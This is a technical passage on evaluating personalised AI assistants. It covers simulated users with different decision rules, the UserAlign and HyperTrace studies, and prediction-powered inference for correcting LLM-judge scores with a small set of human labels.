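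An inconsistent user's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three attributes matter equally, and answers A, B and C have grades of (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three attributes. The user therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. No method that gives each answer a single score can reproduce this pattern.

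The simulated user's own rule must decide which answer wins, never the method's score. The table shows invented win rates against the current version for two methods:

| Simulated users | Method that learns weights | Method that asks about must-haves | Lead of the weight-learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 70% | 62% | +8 |
| Must-haves | 52% | 71% | −19 |
| Inconsistent choice | 58% | 57% | +1 |

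If the developers had tested only weighted-sum users, they would have picked the method that learns weights. The full table shows that each method clearly leads only with users who fit its assumption, so the right choice depends on how real patients decide. If one method had led in all three rows, the developers would have had a much better reason to expect it to lead with patients.

These simulated users still share one attribute list, so at least one more group should care about something the list omits, such as whether to decide tonight, and should say so if the assistant asks. The developers should also vary how freely users talk. Zhu and colleagues tested a car assistant with some simulated users who volunteered their preferences and others who waited to be asked. When the task was to cancel a stop on a route, the assistant satisfied preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often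 for users who volunteered them, and the size of the gap depended on which model played the users.

Adding random noise to the ratings of one kind of user is a weaker test than including different kinds of users. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a simulated rater's scores from those of ten LLM judges. It explained 69 percent of the variance in scores for a simulated student but only 44 percent for a simulated child. Random errors in the training ratings harmed the model less than ratings that avoided both ends of the scale. Although the title refers to human preferences, every rater was a language model with a persona, so the results describe differences between simulations.

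### UserAlign: several kinds of simulated user, then people

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, came close to this sequence. Their method, UserAlign, picks a response for one user from a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. It describes each response y as a list of numbers φ(y) and assumes that the user values it at θ · φ(y), where θ is the user's unknown set of weights. It then repeats three steps:

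1. It finds the response that looks best under the current estimate of θ.
2. It asks the user to compare this response with the one that could still beat it by the most.
3. It discards every θ that conflicts with the user's choice, as if people never made mistakes.

The researchers first tested UserAlign on simulated users who chose with Bradley–Terry noise, simulated users who chose with perfect consistency, and personas played by GPT-4o-mini. The noisy and consistent users both valued food by a weighted sum of spiciness and plant content, so they differed only in noise and fitted UserAlign's assumption about value. The personas were a harder test because GPT-4o-mini chose from a written description instead of a formula.

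The researchers then recruited 960 people. Each made ten comparisons of food suggestions or 20 of images, guided either by UserAlign or by a simpler method that shows random pairs and fits the same kind of model. Participants then chose between the selected response and a standard, unpersonalised one, without knowing which method had made the selection. This choice is an outcome measure because it doesn't use φ or θ. Half the participants played a persona and half followed their own preferences. The table shows how often each kind of response beat the standard one:

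| Condition | Random response from the pool | Random pairs | UserAlign | UserAlign's lead over random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, persona | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% | 10.9 |
| Food, own preferences | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% | 9.1 |
| Images, persona | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% | 8.5 |
| Images, own preferences | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 3.2 |

Asking people about their preferences clearly helped, whichever method chose the questions. UserAlign's lead over random pairs is less certain. Averaged over food and images, the lead was 9.7 points for people playing a persona, with a margin of error of 6.4. For people following their own preferences, it was 6.2 points with a margin of 7.0, so it could be due to chance. Confirming a lead like the one found for food when people followed their own preferences would take about 285 people per group, and the study had 120.

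The final choice may also be biased slightly towards UserAlign. The method keeps showing the current leading response, so many participants had probably chosen the winner several times already and may have stuck with it. The choice also doesn't account for effort, since participants compared only the final responses and did not say whether a dinner suggestion was worth ten comparisons.

### HyperTrace: a new judge but no new human verdicts

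*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) took more limited precautions. Its system keeps five written guesses about what a user wants, such as "concise implementation details". After each choice, it uses a Bradley–Terry formula to give more weight to the guesses that predicted the choice well.

HyperTrace ran on GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash, a model from another provider, graded it. The researchers repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and added a similarity score that needs no LLM judge. They also tested HyperTrace on real choices from PRISM, the 2023 dataset whose participants later took part in PRISM-X. After 20 turns, HyperTrace correctly predicted 61.4 percent of people's choices, compared with 54.4 percent for the best alternative. This is good evidence that it learns something about real preferences.

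Nobody read the responses it wrote, however. Shen and colleagues scored each response y by its similarity S to the old response the user had chosen, c<sup>+</sup>, and to those the user had rejected, C<sup>−</sup>:

$$RA(y) = S(y, c^{+}) - \max_{c \in C^{-}} S(y, c)$$

A new response can score zero or less if it doesn't resemble the chosen one, even if the user would have liked it better than all the old ones.

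The extra score was a useful precaution. On PersonaMem-v2, a dataset of simulated users, HyperTrace came first when Gemini judged similarity, but came behind a simple running list of notes on the automatic similarity score. Two diagnostic measures also gave conflicting results on the step that merges new guesses into long-term memory. Without that step, the system predicted only 54.6 percent of PRISM choices, but its response score rose from 0.07 to 0.11. Only users' verdicts could show which version is better. HyperTrace also gives a model a written profile, and in PRISM-X people liked a model with a written description of them less than the generic model.

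### Correcting many judge scores with few human labels

Patients can't judge every answer, but an LLM judge can. Developers without human labels often check the judge against a second one, which is a poor safeguard. In Han and Kim's study, voters had a clear preference in 23 of the pairings between chatbots. Low-cost judges from Anthropic and Google each agreed with the voters on 22 of these and made the same mistake on the other, so comparing the two judges could not reveal it. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 pairings and was right on seven of them. A developer without the votes who saw Luna disagree with another judge couldn't have known which one to trust.

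*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's error. Let f be the judge's score and Y the human label. The judge scores N items that have no label and n items that have one. The estimate of the average human label is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

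The first term is the judge's average on the unlabelled items, and the second subtracts its average error on the labelled ones. The two sets are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}$$

Unlike MintAdjust, which corrects one metric with others, this works even if every automatic metric has the same bias.

Suppose that a judge and patients both mark conversations as good enough or not. For each of two methods, the judge scores 10,000 conversations, and patients also label a separate 400:

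| | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 10,000 unlabelled conversations | 0.68 | 0.60 | +0.08 |
| Judge, 400 labelled conversations | 0.66 | 0.61 | +0.05 |
| Patients, the same 400 | 0.55 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Judge's average error | +0.11 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Corrected separately | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Corrected with the pooled error of 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.53 | +0.08 |

The judge overrates A by 11 points and B by 3. When the developers correct each method's score for the judge's error on that method, both come out at 0.57 and A's lead disappears. If they pool the labels, they subtract 7 points from both scores, which leaves A's false 8-point lead unchanged.

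The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and patients disagree. Suppose they disagree on 25 percent of the labelled conversations for each method. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance of f − Y is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average error, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_A) = \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.25 - 0.11^2}{400} \approx 0.00062$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_B) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.25 - 0.03^2}{400} \approx 0.00065$$

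The difference has a standard error of √0.00127 ≈ 0.036, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0 ± 7 points. Either method could still be 5 points better, so this result doesn't prove that they are equal. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 2,600 labels per method. With the pooled correction, the labels cancel out of the comparison, and the developers would report a lead of 8 ± 1.3 points. That result looks far more precise because it leaves out the uncertainty about the judge's bias.

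The judge's 20,000 unlabelled scores added almost no precision here. The 800 human labels alone give a difference of −3 ± 6.9 points, an interval about as wide as the corrected one. If the judge disagreed with patients only 15 percent of the time, the corrected interval would shrink to ±5.4 points.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's scores by a factor λ, which is lower for a less informative judge. In the notation of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate is

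$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}})$$

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate. In the example, the best λ is about 0.5 for both methods, which gives estimates of 0.56 for A and 0.575 for B, a difference of −1.5 ± 6.0 points.

If both methods answer the same prompts, the developers can apply the correction to the difference in scores between the two answers to each prompt. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that, with many unlabelled prompts, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's score differences and people's, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the labels. Judges tend to save fewer labels when comparing two systems than when scoring one. On web-browsing tasks, Li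 found a median correlation between judges and experts of 0.62 for single agents but 0.46 for differences between agents, which implies savings of about 38 and 21 percent.

### What the correction assumes

The corrected score estimates whatever the labels measure. If annotators apply the method's own rubric, the correction gives a better estimate of the rubric score, which is still a diagnostic measure. If a "gold" judge supplies the labels, any error it shares with the cheaper judge remains.

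The labelled items also have to be a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues assume that an item's chance of being labelled doesn't depend on its label or on the judge's verdict. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably break this assumption, because people with strong opinions are more likely to leave them. Angelopoulos and colleagues also require the judge to be independent of the data. Developers who have tuned the judge's prompt on the 400 labels therefore need fresh labels for the correction.

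Labels from an earlier version are a poor substitute for new ones. Li studied 20 pairs of successive coding agents, using software tests to check whether their code worked. Judges accepted a larger share of the failed code when it came from stronger agents. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by the share of working code that the judge accepts minus the share of failed code that it accepts. For one judge, this divisor was typically about 0.25, so any change in its error rates between versions had about four times the effect.

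A check for differential bias can miss enough bias to matter. On mathematics questions, Fiedler compared two models whose true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and found no significant difference in how well the judge assessed them. But a shared correction put one model 8.9 points behind with high confidence, while separate corrections with PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind. Separate corrections can also fail if the judge is very poor. On biology questions, they estimated a lead of 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler recommends making weaker claims when the judge is that unreliable.

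The formulas above also treat conversations as independent. If each patient contributes several, the developers should calculate the interval by resampling patients. They also need to adjust for any mismatch in units, such as when the judge scores single replies but patients rate whole conversations. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem in search, where people label documents but the metric is calculated for a whole query. Very small samples make the intervals too narrow. In Li's simulations, 95 percent intervals contained the true difference 89.8 percent of the time with 20 labelled tasks and 94.1 percent with 80.

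### Reading the two results together

Once the patients' verdicts are in, the developers can combine them with the diagnostic measures:

| Diagnostic | Outcome | Conclusion | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The method works as designed and users are better served, but the match may not be the reason | Give some users answers written for somebody else's profile and see whether the benefit shrinks |
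| Up | Flat | The method works as designed, but the list misses what users care about or the questions cost too much effort | Read users' reasons, then show new users the finished answers without making them answer the questions |
| Flat | Up | Users are better served for a reason the developers didn't intend, or they like longer or more flattering answers | Compare answers of equal length and test for flattery |
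| Flat | Flat | The method neither improves the match nor helps users | Give the assistant the full profile; if users still don't benefit, replace the list before improving the questions |

"Flat" should mean that the interval rules out the smallest worthwhile benefit. In the worked example, if a lead of 5 points would justify a release, a result of 0 ± 7 points is inconclusive, and the next step is to collect more labels. If the outcome gets worse, the developers shouldn't release the new version, however much the match improved.

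If the match improves but the outcome stays flat, the method would count as a success in a circular evaluation. Developers can still learn from this result that better questions about the same attributes are unlikely to help. If new users prefer the finished answers when they don't have to answer any questions, the effort of answering was the problem. Otherwise, the attribute list or its weights are probably wrong.

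### What a small team can afford and claim

Asking people can be cheap for everyday tasks. Pădurean and colleagues paid $1.80 for a session of about 7.5 minutes, so their 960 participants cost about $1,700 before platform fees. Recruiting patients with real symptoms and clinicians to check answers costs much more. An LLM judge may not reduce that cost much. In Li's coding data, adding a judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5 percent.

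A small team should therefore look for large effects first. Detecting a win rate of 80 percent takes roughly two dozen independent choices, while detecting 55 percent takes 785. UserAlign's advantage over the standard response was large enough to detect in a very small study, but its advantage over random pairs was not. Comparing a new method with the generic assistant also matters more, because outperforming a similar method is of little use if neither one helps.

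A team that can't collect outcome data can still use diagnostic measures to find bugs, discard weak versions and choose which version to test on people later. It can claim that its assistant recovers a stated preference more accurately or needs fewer questions to do so. If a crossed test shows the same advantage, the team can add that it holds for simulated users who follow several different rules. The team still can't claim that users prefer the assistant or that the assistant helps them.

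Even a claim about simulated users should state how the team built them. Zhu and colleagues had simulated clients judge two revisions of a contract. With detailed personas, the clients accepted one revision 17 percentage points more often than the other. Without personas, they accepted that same revision 16 points less often, although other differences in the prompts may have contributed to the reversal. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat their simulated results as hypotheses to test with people.
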